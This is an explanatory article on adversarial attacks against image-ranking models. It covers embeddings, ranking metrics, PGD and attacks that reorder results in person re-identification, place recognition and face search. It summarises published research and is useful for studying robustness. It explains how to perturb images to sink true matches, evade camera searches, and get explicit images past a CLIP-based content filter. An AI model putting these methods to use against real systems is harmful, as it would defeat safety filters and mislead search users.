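# Adversarial attacks on ranking lists: how objectives, losses and metrics differ from attacks on labels

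## What does a ranking model output, and what is an attack on it?

An adversarial attack on a ranking is a small, deliberate change to an image or text that alters the order in which a search system returns its results. In these systems, a user supplies an input, called the query, and the system sorts the items in a database, called the candidates, by their similarity to the query. For example, a phone owner might use one photograph of a friend to find every other picture of that person. A robot can work out roughly where it is by finding the stored street photographs that look most like its camera image.

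Researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and most of the tools still come from that work. Ranking models are also easy to disturb. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two leading models for recognising places. They changed each colour value in the query image by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see. After the attack, a correct match came first for at most 0.2% of queries on four benchmarks.

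### From embeddings to an ordered list

In most current systems, a neural network maps each input to a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is treated as the coordinates of a point. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers for a face, while BoQ uses 12,288 for a street scene. The system embeds the whole database in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the same network and sorts the candidates by their distance from it.

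Two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose a shopper uploads a photograph of a lamp, which the network maps to (1, 0), and the database holds four product photographs:

| Candidate | Same lamp? | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 |
| B | no | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 2 |
| C | yes | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 3 |
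| D | no | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 4 |

The distance here is straight-line distance. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, where a larger value means a closer match. Both measures give the same order in this example because every embedding has length one, as in FaceNet, so the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

The output is that order, A, B, C, D, and does not include the word "lamp". B's place depends on the other items in the database as well as on its distance of 0.63, since B would come first if A were not there.

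Because the model needs no list of classes, it can rank things absent from its training data, and the standard tests measure this ability. For example, *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (2015) introduced *Stanford Online Products*, a dataset of 120,053 photographs of 22,634 eBay products. The training set covers 11,318 products and the test set covers the other 11,316, so a classifier trained on the first set would have no output class for any product in the second.

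Training has to bring matching items together and keep others apart. Schroff and colleagues did it with the triplet loss, which takes a query *q*, a positive *p* (a candidate that truly matches) and a negative *n* (one that does not):

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(q,p)^2 - d(q,n)^2 + \alpha\bigr)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, which they set to 0.2. The loss is zero once the positive is closer than the negative by at least the margin. The lamp example contains four such triplets, and three of them have zero loss. For A and B, for example, the sum is 0.08 − 0.40 + 0.2 = −0.12, so the loss is zero. Only C and B give a positive loss, 0.80 − 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.60, because B is closer to the query than C is. A training step changes the network's weights to move C closer to the query and B farther away.

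In a large database, nearly all triplets look like the first three, and training on them does not improve the network. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched each batch of about 1,800 images for hard triplets. They found that always choosing the hardest negative sometimes made the network collapse early in training, so that it mapped every face to the same point.

### Scoring the list

The simplest score is recall at *k*, or R@k. A query gets 1 if at least one positive appears among the first *k* results and 0 otherwise, and R@k is the average over all queries. (This differs from the usual meaning of "recall" in text search, which is the share of all relevant items that the system found.) The lamp query gets 1 at *k* = 1 because the first result, A, is a positive.

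Unlike R@1, average precision depends on where C ranks. It is the average of the precision values at the position of each positive, where precision is the share of results up to that point that are positives. A is first, so its precision is 1/1. C is third, with two positives among the first three results, so its precision is 2/3. The average is 0.83, and a list with both lamps at the top would score 1. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this number over all queries. *Person Re-identification* (2016), a survey of systems that look for the same person across cameras, explains that researchers report mAP alongside top-rank accuracy because two systems may be equally good at finding the first true match while one is much worse at finding the rest.

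An attack can lower average precision without changing R@1. If D overtakes C, R@1 for this query stays at 1 and average precision falls to 0.75. If B overtakes A instead, R@1 drops to 0 and average precision to 0.58.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change that is small by some agreed measure and chosen to do as much harm as possible. For images, the usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker has a budget, ε, and may alter every pixel value by up to that amount. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often state ε in units of 1/255 of the range, the smallest step the file can record. Researchers use this measure for convenience, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance matches human perception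 perfectly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why one step per pixel can matter. It starts from a model whose output is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε increases the output by ε*mn*. With ε fixed, this increase grows with *n*, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

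A neural network is not a weighted sum, but near any given image it often behaves much like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient shows, for each pixel, which direction raises some loss *L* and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the directions and moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

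Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attacker then clips the pixel values so that they stay within ε of the original and within the valid range for an image. PGD can start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget.

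Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this, somewhat optimistically, as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that PGD can stall because of a poor choice of step size or loss. They combined two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks and tested the set on more than 50 published classifiers. All but two were less accurate under attack than their developers had reported. A model's accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and can be well above it.

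What loss should the attacker raise? A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. If *y* is the true class and *z* stands for the scores, a natural choice is

$$L = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which is the best wrong score minus the right one. Suppose the network gives "lamp" 5.1 and its runner-up, "vase", 3.2. The loss is −1.9, and the attack succeeds as soon as it rises above zero. Carlini and Wagner popularised the targeted form of this loss, which pushes an image into one chosen wrong class. They compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on and that earlier attacks had commonly used.

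### Access, and who can change what

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. This limits the attacker less than it might seem, because they can train a substitute model, attack it and hope that the same perturbation works on the original. One of the hardened classifiers that Mądry and colleagues built kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against attacks transferred from a substitute. For a ranking, full access also includes the database. Kira and colleagues gave their attacker both the weights and the embeddings of all stored images.

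Attackers also differ in which inputs they can change. Anyone who uploads or intercepts a query image can change all of its pixels. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, imagine a dishonest advertising company that alters shoppers' query images in transit to favour certain products. Kira and colleagues consider only attacks on the query, reasoning that a robot's map is built offline and is read-only.

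A seller cannot choose what shoppers search for, but supplies the product photograph and can perturb it so that it ranks higher. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a broader attack, in which the attacker adds or alters one stored item so that it ranks near the top for as many unrelated queries as possible.

An attacker may also be a person who does not want a camera search to find them. In the usual set-up, which *CHIRLA* (2025) describes, an operator submits a picture of someone and the system ranks a gallery of camera images by similarity to it. The person sought is a candidate here and wants to rank lower. They can rarely edit the footage, but they can change how they look, as in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021). A per-pixel budget is a poor way to describe that kind of change.

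### Why the rank itself gives no direction

Whoever the attacker is, the thing they want to change is a rank, and PGD needs a gradient. The rank of a candidate *c* is one plus the number of other candidates that lie closer to the query:

$$\mathrm{rank}(c) = 1 + \sum_{x \neq c} \mathbf{1}\bigl[d(q,x) < d(q,c)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2020) note in *Smooth-AP* that such a count is hard to optimise with gradients, because the step function has zero gradient almost everywhere and jumps at the remaining points.

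In the lamp example, suppose an attacker perturbs the query so that its embedding rotates from (1, 0) towards B. All four distances change continuously from the start, but the list remains A, B, C, D for the first 18 degrees. Then D passes C, and average precision drops from 0.83 to 0.75. At about 27 degrees B passes A, and average precision drops again, to 0.50. At the starting point, the gradient of any rank is zero for every pixel, so PGD on a rank would leave the query unchanged.

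A class label jumps in the same way, but classification attacks handle this easily because whether the label is right depends on a single comparison, between the true class's score and the highest other score. A candidate's rank depends on many comparisons, such as 60,500 when one image from the test half of Stanford Online Products is the query and the rest are candidates. Perturbing the query changes its distance to every candidate at once, while perturbing a candidate changes only that candidate's distance to the query. Every item that the perturbed candidate overtakes still drops one place.

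The attacker must therefore optimise a surrogate, a differentiable function of the distances that replaces the count. Zhou and colleagues built theirs from the triplet loss, writing the order they wanted as a set of inequalities between distances. Such a surrogate is imperfect. Brown and colleagues observe that the triplet loss falls by the same amount when a negative's lead over a positive shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 as when it goes from 0.2 to −0.1, although only the second change alters the list.

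## Why can an attack change the label and leave the ranking intact?

An attacker who needs a differentiable replacement for the rank might reach for a loss that already exists. Many ranking models begin as classifiers. Their developers train a network to recognise a fixed set of people or products, then drop its last layer and use the numbers that fed that layer as the embedding. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, attacked a model of this kind. A standard image network, ResNet-50, turned each photograph of a pedestrian into an embedding *f* of 2,048 numbers. During training, a final layer turned *f* into one score for each of 751 people:

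$$p = Wf + b$$

Each row of *W* holds the weights for one person, and *b* holds one constant per person. An attacker with access to the weights can put this layer back, run an ordinary label attack on a photograph and submit the result as a query. Because *W* and *b* stay fixed, the attack can change the scores only by moving the embedding *f*, but this movement may not reorder the list.

### An example in two dimensions

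Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and the classifier uses only the sign of *x*, so the class boundary is the line *x* = 0. The query lies at (0.2, 2.0), a positive at (0.1, 2.0) and a negative at (1.5, 2.0). All three fall in the same class, which can easily happen when the classifier wasn't trained on the people in the photographs. The attacker perturbs the positive to make it rank below the negative, which is 1.30 from the query.

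| Positive's new position | Length of the move | Label | Distance to query | First in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2.0), no attack | 0 | original | 0.10 | positive |
| (−0.1, 2.0) | 0.20 | changed | 0.30 | positive |
| (0.1, 3.5) | 1.50 | original | 1.50 | negative |
| (−1.2, 2.0) | 1.30 | changed | 1.40 | negative |

A short step to the left changes the label but not the order. A label attack would not take the long step upwards that changes only the order, because the class score does not depend on *y* and its gradient in that direction is zero. It could still damage the ranking as a side effect if it kept moving left long after the label had changed and reached the position in the last row.

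The model of Zheng and colleagues has many directions like *y*. Its embedding has 2,048 coordinates and the model computes 751 class scores, so the embedding can move in at least 1,297 independent directions without changing any score. Moving in these directions can still change its distances to other embeddings. The attacker's gain depends on how far small pixel changes can push the embedding along them, which can't be determined from the number of directions alone.

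### Test identities outside the training classes

Like Stanford Online Products, Market-1501 has separate classes for training and testing. It contains photographs of pedestrians from six cameras on a university campus, with 751 people for training and another 750 for testing. A label attack needs a label to push the image away from, but none of the model's labels is correct for a test person, so Zheng and colleagues used the label the model predicted.

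The attack lowers the guessed person's score by moving *f* against that person's row of weights in the formula for *p*. Another version raises the least likely person's score by moving *f* along that person's row. Both rows describe people in the training set. If the query shows a stranger whom the model mistakes for one of them, moving *f* away from the guessed person is only loosely related to moving it away from the stranger's other photographs.

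In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) faced the same problem and also resorted to predicted labels. They trained one network design on four face datasets, computed perturbations on one of the resulting models and tested them on the others. For each of 10,000 pairs of photographs, they tried to make one person's photograph match another person's by changing each pixel by at most 10 of 255 levels. An attempt succeeded if the two embeddings came closer than a threshold at which the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people.

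Zhong and Deng computed perturbations on a face recognition model trained on VGGFace2 and tested them on one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The perturbations fooled the second model in 31.92% of pairs when they targeted the label, and in 65.95% when they targeted the distance between embeddings. With iterative attacks, targeting the distance succeeded at least 1.9 times as often as targeting the label in all twelve combinations of models. Zhong and Deng suggest this is because accurate labels are lacking and because embedding spaces resemble each other more than the classifiers on top of them do. Their test measures transfer between models and uses a fixed threshold, so it is only indirect evidence about rankings.

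### The class boundary is gone at test time

Even if the label were correct, the attack would change something other than what the search system uses. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* that such systems discard the class boundaries after training and compare distances. An attack can therefore push an image over a boundary the system no longer uses while largely preserving the image's distances to other images, as in the second row of the table.

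Measurements of embeddings are consistent with this. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), attacks on a face classifier changed the label but left the embeddings farther from the centre of the new class than attacks guided by embedding distances did. *FDA* (2019), which proposes an attack on a network's internal features, reports that attacks on class scores leave information about the clean image in those features.

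The same gap affects models trained to resist attacks. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on adversarial images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then retrained only the last layer on clean images. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8% for one network and from 53.1% to 50.2% for a larger one, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. On these figures, a small part of the robustness was in the last layer, which a search system discards.

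### First place is only one position

A label attack succeeds once a single wrong class scores higher than the right one. In a ranking, placing one wrong item above the right ones can do little damage. Suppose a query has ten positives in the first ten places and an attack inserts one negative above them. R@1 for the query drops from 1 to 0, but average precision only drops to 0.80, and the first ten results still contain nine of the ten matches. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) therefore argue in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* that an attack on retrieval has to lower positives throughout the list.

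Zheng and colleagues show the difference most clearly on CIFAR-10, where the ranking is of classes. With a budget of 16 levels, pushing each image towards its least likely class cut the model's accuracy from 93.14% to 0.03%, but the right class still had one of the five highest scores for 45.58% of images. Their own attack, which pushes the embedding towards the opposite of its original direction, reduced that share to 0.76%. On Market-1501 with the same budget, the least-likely-class attack left a true match in first place for 4.87% of queries and in the top ten for 14.31%. The embedding attack left one in the top ten for 2.88%.

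Ranks also depend on the rest of the database. A classifier's answer for an image depends only on the image and the model, so the attacker can check in advance whether an attack has worked. In the two-dimensional example, moving the positive to (0.1, 3.5) succeeds only because a negative lies 1.30 from the query. If the nearest negative were at (2.5, 2.0), 2.30 away, the same move would fail until someone added a negative closer to the query than the moved positive.

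Finally, large changes in the scores may leave the order untouched. A ranking uses only comparisons between scores, so applying any increasing function to them gives the same list. The four lamp photographs have cosine similarities to the query of 0.96, 0.80, 0.60 and 0. If we add a third coordinate, equal to zero, to every embedding, and an attack then rotates the query's embedding by 80 degrees towards this new axis, every similarity shrinks by the same factor, cos 80° or about 0.17. The similarities become 0.17, 0.14, 0.10 and 0, and the list is still A, B, C, D.

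The same perturbation would defeat a login system that accepts any pair with a similarity above 0.5, because the system would now reject the best match. Like a ranking, a class label does not change when all the scores pass through the same increasing function, because the highest score stays highest. An attacker who measures success by how far the scores or the embedding moved can therefore overestimate the damage to a list.

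### A direct test on pedestrian photographs

Bai and colleagues tested these arguments with a comparison on Market-1501, using 3,368 query images and a gallery of 19,732 candidates. They perturbed the gallery images by at most 5 of 255 intensity levels. Their main model, a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier, ranked candidates by the distance between embeddings of length one.

Their attack drops the training loss and uses PGD, in steps of one level, to raise the squared Euclidean distance between the query *q* and a gallery image *x* of the same person:

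$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(x_n + \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x_n}\lVert f(q) - f(x_n)\rVert_2^2\bigr)\Bigr)$$

A distance attack of about six small steps cut the model's mAP from 77.52 to 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 100, a loss of more than 99%. The mean distance between queries and their true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. An iterative label attack on the same model lowered mAP by about a third, to 52.93. A distance attack with a single large step lowered it to 7.05.

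The distance attack did not depend on how the model was trained. The score of a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss fell from 67.86 to 0.211. On a second set of pedestrian photographs, DukeMTMC-reID, the main model's score fell from 67.72 to 0.178.

Bai and colleagues also describe a targeted variant, which reverses the sign of the step to move a gallery image closer to a query showing a different person. In one example, the similarity between two different people rose from 0.120 to 0.803. Perturbed images then filled many of the top places, and a search for a woman returned photographs of men. They support this variant with example lists but give no mAP figure. In the untargeted attack, the attacker cannot control which images move up to replace the true matches.

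They then tested whether perturbations computed on the main model worked on others:

| Model under test | Clean mAP | mAP with images perturbed on the main model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.21 | 25.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.08 | 29.42 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 67.86 | 24.11 |
| HACNN | 75.28 | 43.51 |
| Mancs | 82.50 | 34.68 |

HACNN and Mancs were leading re-identification models at the time. Every figure in the last column is lower than the 52.93 that remained after the label attack on the main model, even though that attack had full access to the model. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, improved transfer further and brought HACNN down to 37.98. Attacking three models at once left the fourth, the main model, with 14.55. Perturbations computed for Euclidean distance did less harm when the system ranked by a Mahalanobis distance, which weights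 and combines the coordinates differently.

The gap between 52.93 and 0.367 overstates the effect of the choice of loss, because the distance attack also had more information. It had the query image and knew which gallery images matched it, while a label attack uses only the image it perturbs. Somebody hiding from a camera search would not normally know which photograph the operator will submit.

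### How much damage label attacks do

The experiments of Zheng and colleagues come closer to a test of the loss alone. They perturbed queries, and their embedding attack needs only the query's own original embedding, with no knowledge of the database. They compared it with three label attacks on Market-1501, where the clean mAP was 70.28:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | mAP after the strongest label attack | mAP after the embedding attack |
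|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.76 | 63.93 |
| 4 | 43.02 | 38.24 |
| 8 | 17.93 | 7.84 |
| 12 | 6.83 | 2.03 |
| 16 | 3.09 | 0.72 |

With the smallest budget, the label attack does slightly more harm. With larger budgets, the embedding attack does more, and at 8 levels it leaves the ranking with less than half the accuracy that the label attack does. But the label attack also badly damages the ranking, reducing mAP from 70 to 18. The pattern was similar on photographs of birds, with 100 species for training and 100 others for testing. At 8 levels, the strongest label attack reduced mAP from 19.51 to 7.57, and the embedding attack reduced it to 4.77.

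Results were less consistent on a stronger model, which compares pedestrians part by part. At 16 levels, the embedding attack lowered its mAP from 77.14 to 21.52, and a label attack with one full-size step lowered it to 24.40. The two iterative label attacks, which did more harm than the one-step attack on the first model at 8 levels, left this model's mAP above 50. One weak label attack is therefore poor evidence that label attacks in general fail against a system. The gap between label and pairwise attacks also depends on the network. It ranged from about 43 percentage points to about 5 across the six retrieval networks that Li and colleagues tested.

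### When the two attacks should coincide

An idealised model helps explain this spread. In it, all embeddings have length one, all candidates of a class sit at a single point, that point is also the class's row in *W*, and the entries of *b* are equal. A query's score for a class then equals its cosine similarity to each candidate in that class, up to a constant shared by all classes. The candidates of the predicted class therefore come first in the list, so a successful label attack on the query must also put wrong items at the top.

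Training a classifier moves a network partway towards this arrangement. *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (2020) proves that cross-entropy is an upper bound on a pairwise loss that is low when classes are tight and far apart, so lowering cross-entropy tends to lower the pairwise loss too. However, this result applies to the classes in the training data, and test identities may not form such tight, well-separated clusters.

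Even in the ideal case, a label attack on a candidate doesn't move it below the other class in the ranking. If two class centres are at right angles and the query is at the first, a positive that rotates from the first centre towards the second changes its label after 45 degrees. It is then 45 degrees from the query, while the items of the other class are at 90, so it still ranks above all of them. It has to rotate 90 degrees before a negative can pass it. If the query rotates instead, 45 degrees is enough to put the whole other class first. This may partly explain why the label attack of Bai and colleagues, who perturbed candidates, had so little effect.

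A label attack can be more effective than an embedding attack when the task is classification and the test classes are the same as the training classes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 levels, the best label attack of Zheng and colleagues cut accuracy to 15.50%, while their embedding attack cut it only to 57.00%.

### Evidence from recent encoders

These comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and many systems now build on large general-purpose encoders. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run both a label attack and a ranking attack on the same encoder of this kind and score both on retrieval, though two studies come close.

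Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between an image's original and perturbed features, with a typical pixel change of about 2.5 levels. On the easy version of a benchmark of Oxford buildings, it cut the smallest model's mAP from 82.1 to 0.6 and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. They also ran a label attack on the smallest model and measured its effect on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The label attack lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.8, while an attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 9.2. A label attack on such an encoder can evidently do a lot of damage to a task it wasn't designed for, but its effect on a ranking remains unmeasured.

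In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured retrieval with CLIP, which embeds images and captions in one space, and object detection with DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned for that task. Perturbations of up to 8 levels that reduced DenseCLIP's detection score from 24.0 to 0 hardly affected CLIP's retrieval, lowering R@1 from 46.24% to 42.08%. An attack on CLIP's matching of images and text reduced R@1 to 0.1% but lowered the detection score only to 20.3.

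This looks like a modern version of Bai and colleagues' result, with an even wider gap, but the two attacks were computed on networks with different weights. Fine-tuning alone can stop a perturbation from transferring. When Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned all of DINOv2's weights for classification, label attacks computed on the original encoder left the new model 92.0% accurate, compared with 4.4% when the encoder had not changed. The failure of the detection attack against CLIP may therefore be due as much to the change in weights as to the change in task.

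## How does an attacker ruin a ranking without choosing a new order?

An attacker who only wants a search to fail does not have to decide which results should replace the right ones. For example, someone who wants a robot to get lost does not care which wrong street the search returns. These attacks differ mainly in what the attacker has to know. The simplest needs only the model and the query, while the most direct also needs the database embeddings and a list of the true matches.

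### Moving the query's embedding

Write *f*(*x*) for the embedding of an image *x*, scaled to length one. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that moves the query's embedding as far as possible from its clean position:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this objective to test current encoders. A query's true matches normally lie close to it, so moving the query far enough also moves it away from them. The attacker needs the model's gradients and the query image, but not labels or access to the database. The distance attack of Bai and colleagues also requires knowing which images match the query. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) describes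 the same aim for image retrieval, person re-identification and face search.

The embedding attack of Zheng and colleagues, which later appeared in a journal as *U-Turn* (2023), looks different at first. It pulls the perturbed query *x′* towards the point opposite the clean embedding by minimising

$$\lVert f(x') + f(x)\rVert^2$$

For embeddings of length one, however, this is the same attack. If *c* is the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings, the first expression equals 2 − 2*c* and the second equals 2 + 2*c*. They always add up to 4, so raising one lowers the other.

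If the query reached −*f*(*x*), every similarity would change sign and the list would come back in reverse order. That isn't always the worst outcome. In the lamp example, A and C are the positives, and the query can rotate in either direction:

| Rotation of the query | Squared distance moved | List | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.83 |
| 60° towards B | 1 | B, D, A, C | 0.42 |
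| 60° towards C | 1 | C, A, B, D | 1.00 |
| 180° | 4 | D, C, B, A | 0.50 |

The attacker's objective measures only how far the embedding moves, so the two 60-degree rotations get the same score, although the first produces the worst possible list and the second the best. The largest possible move does less damage than the first rotation. In a large database, moving the query this far should rarely leave the list undamaged, because the positives usually lie together near the clean query and many negatives surround wherever the query might move.

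Both formulas also have a gradient of zero for every pixel at the clean image, because the distance moved is zero there, which is its minimum. Zheng and colleagues give a gradient for the first step that points from *f*(*x*) towards −*f*(*x*), but it omits the effect of scaling the embedding to length one. A move straight towards the origin only shortens the embedding, and the scaling undoes that. An attacker can avoid the zero gradient by starting from a random point within the budget, or by leaving the perturbed embedding unscaled.

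Zheng and colleagues' attack harmed rankings more than label attacks did, except at the smallest budget, and its perturbations transferred between networks. On Market-1501, with a budget of 16 levels, queries perturbed on a ResNet-50 cut the R@1 of a separately trained DenseNet-121 from 89.96% to 10.24%. A correct match still appeared in the top ten for 25.71% of queries.

### Making the query retrieve another image's results

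The attacker can also move the query towards a chosen point. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) aims to let people search with a private photograph without uploading it, for example to check whether a website is using a picture of them.

The user starts from a harmless image, which Tolias and colleagues call the carrier, such as a flower. The private photograph is the target. The attack changes the carrier until its embedding matches the target's:

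$$\min_x \; 1 - f(x)^\top f(x_t) + \lambda\lVert x - x_c\rVert^2$$

Here *x*ₜ is the target and *x*꜀ is the carrier. The first term is one minus the cosine similarity, so it reaches zero when the two embeddings match. The search system then returns the same list for both images, whatever its database contains. The user therefore gets the target's ranking without knowing it in advance, and needs only the target image and the model.

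The second term keeps the picture close to the carrier, and λ sets its weight. There is no fixed limit on how much the pixels can change. Tolias and colleagues set λ to zero in most of their experiments. The target itself would then be a perfect solution, but the optimiser started from the flower and produced images that still looked much more like the flower than the target.

The attack succeeds if mAP stays the same. On a benchmark of Paris buildings, an AlexNet system scored 41.3 whether the queries were the real ones or perturbed images of flowers. In this test, the attacker knew how the system pooled its features, meaning how it combined features from different parts of the image into one embedding. When the system used a different kind of pooling, mAP fell by as much as 4.4 points. Tolias and colleagues reduced the drop to 0.1 points by matching the distribution of values in each of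 the network's feature channels instead of the final embedding.

Image size was a bigger problem. When a ResNet-18 system shrank images to 512 pixels, mAP dropped by 20.7 points from 49.7. The drop was 11.9 points if the attacker had blurred the image during optimisation, which makes the result depend less on the fine detail that shrinking destroys.

The attack failed on a network the attacker had not optimised against. Tolias and colleagues optimised flower images against AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then used them as queries with VGG16. VGG16's mAP was 54.0 with the real queries and 6.6 with the flower images. To copy a list, the perturbed image must land at a particular point in the new network's embedding space, while an untargeted attack only needs to move the image away from the true matches.

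The perturbations were also larger than in most of the attacks described so far. In one set of tests with λ at zero, the mean squared change corresponded to about 34 of 255 levels per colour value, and the similarity to the target was 0.990. Raising λ to 10 reduced the change to about 7 levels, but the similarity fell to 0.767. Visible noise on a flower is acceptable to a user who wants to hide the target, but not to someone secretly altering another person's query.

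Croce and colleagues used a looser target in a test of content filters. Their filter gave each image the label of the most similar picture among 1,500 examples labelled safe, explicit or in between. An attack could therefore succeed by making any safe example the nearest neighbour. The attacker knew the encoder but not the examples, and moved each explicit image towards 16 other safe images at once, with a budget of 8 levels. With one CLIP encoder, the attack cut the share of explicit images that the filter recognised from 91.6% to 4.2%, and the filter labelled 89.0% of them safe.

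### Reversing the training triplets

Moving an embedding changes the order indirectly. An attacker with labelled images can target the order directly by swapping the positive and the negative in the triplet loss.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, did this for pedestrian photographs. For each perturbed photograph *x′* in a training batch, their mis-ranking loss is

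$$L = \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_n d(x',n)^2 - \min_p d(x',p)^2 + \Delta\Bigr)$$

where *n* runs over photographs of other people, *p* over photographs of the same person, and Δ is a margin. The attacker lowers this loss. It pairs the farthest negative with the nearest positive, the pair that is hardest to reverse. When it reaches zero, every negative in the batch is closer to *x′* than any positive.

With a margin of 0.2, D and A give the unperturbed lamp query a loss of 2.00 − 0.08 + 0.2 = 2.12. The 60-degree rotation towards B reduces the loss to zero because it puts both negatives before both positives. The 180-degree rotation leaves a loss of 0.6 because C, a positive, ranks above B, a negative. The loss therefore identifies the worst of the four lists, which the distance moved does not.

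Wang and colleagues trained a network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation for it, instead of optimising each image separately. Training required the re-identification model's gradients and photographs labelled by identity, but the trained network can perturb photographs of new people without labels. They also added a loss that kept the images looking natural and another that attacked the label.

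With a budget of 16 levels, the full attack reduced R@1 on Market-1501 from 73.0–91.8% to 0.9–5.0% across ten models. One of them was PCB, the part-by-part design, which still had an R@1 of 34.00% after Zheng and colleagues' embedding attack with the same budget. Its R@1 was 5.0% after the full attack and 6.1% after the PGD attack that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison. The two groups used different versions of PCB, but the gap suggests that the earlier figure was due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

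To separate the effects of the losses, Wang and colleagues retrained their network with different combinations and attacked a model called AlignedReID:

| Loss used by the attacker | R@1 (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 91.8 | 79.1 |
| standard label loss | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| modified label loss | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| mis-ranking loss | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| modified label loss and mis-ranking loss | 1.4 | 2.3 |

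According to Wang and colleagues, the standard label loss did poorly partly because it conflicted with the loss for natural appearance. Their modified label loss, which spreads part of its target over all the wrong people, is the fairer comparison. The mis-ranking loss alone left only a third as many correct first results as the modified label loss, and combining these two losses worked best. The budget size also mattered, as the combined attack at 10 levels left 24.4% of first results correct (R@1).

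A perturbation network trained against AlignedReID also reduced HACNN from 90.6% to 14.8% and PCB from 88.6% to 31.7%.

### Attacking first place

A robot that looks for its position may use only the first result, and one wrong image in that place is then enough. Kira and colleagues therefore compare the nearest positive with the nearest negative. Their rank score for a perturbed query is

$$s(x') = m + \min_p \lVert f(x') - p\rVert - \min_n \lVert f(x') - n\rVert$$

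with a margin *m* of 0.1. Here *p* and *n* are embeddings of positives and negatives in the database. A wrong image overtakes every positive once the score exceeds *m*, because the nearest negative is then closer than the nearest positive. The attacker raises the score with PGD and keeps the perturbed image that reached the highest value.

This attack requires more knowledge than any other in this section. The attacker must have the stored embeddings and know which ones come from images of the right place, called positives. On two of the study's four benchmarks, a positive is any image taken within 25 metres of the query. To save work, Kira and colleagues include only the five negatives nearest to the clean query in the score. Some other image may come first after the attack, so they rank the whole database again to judge success.

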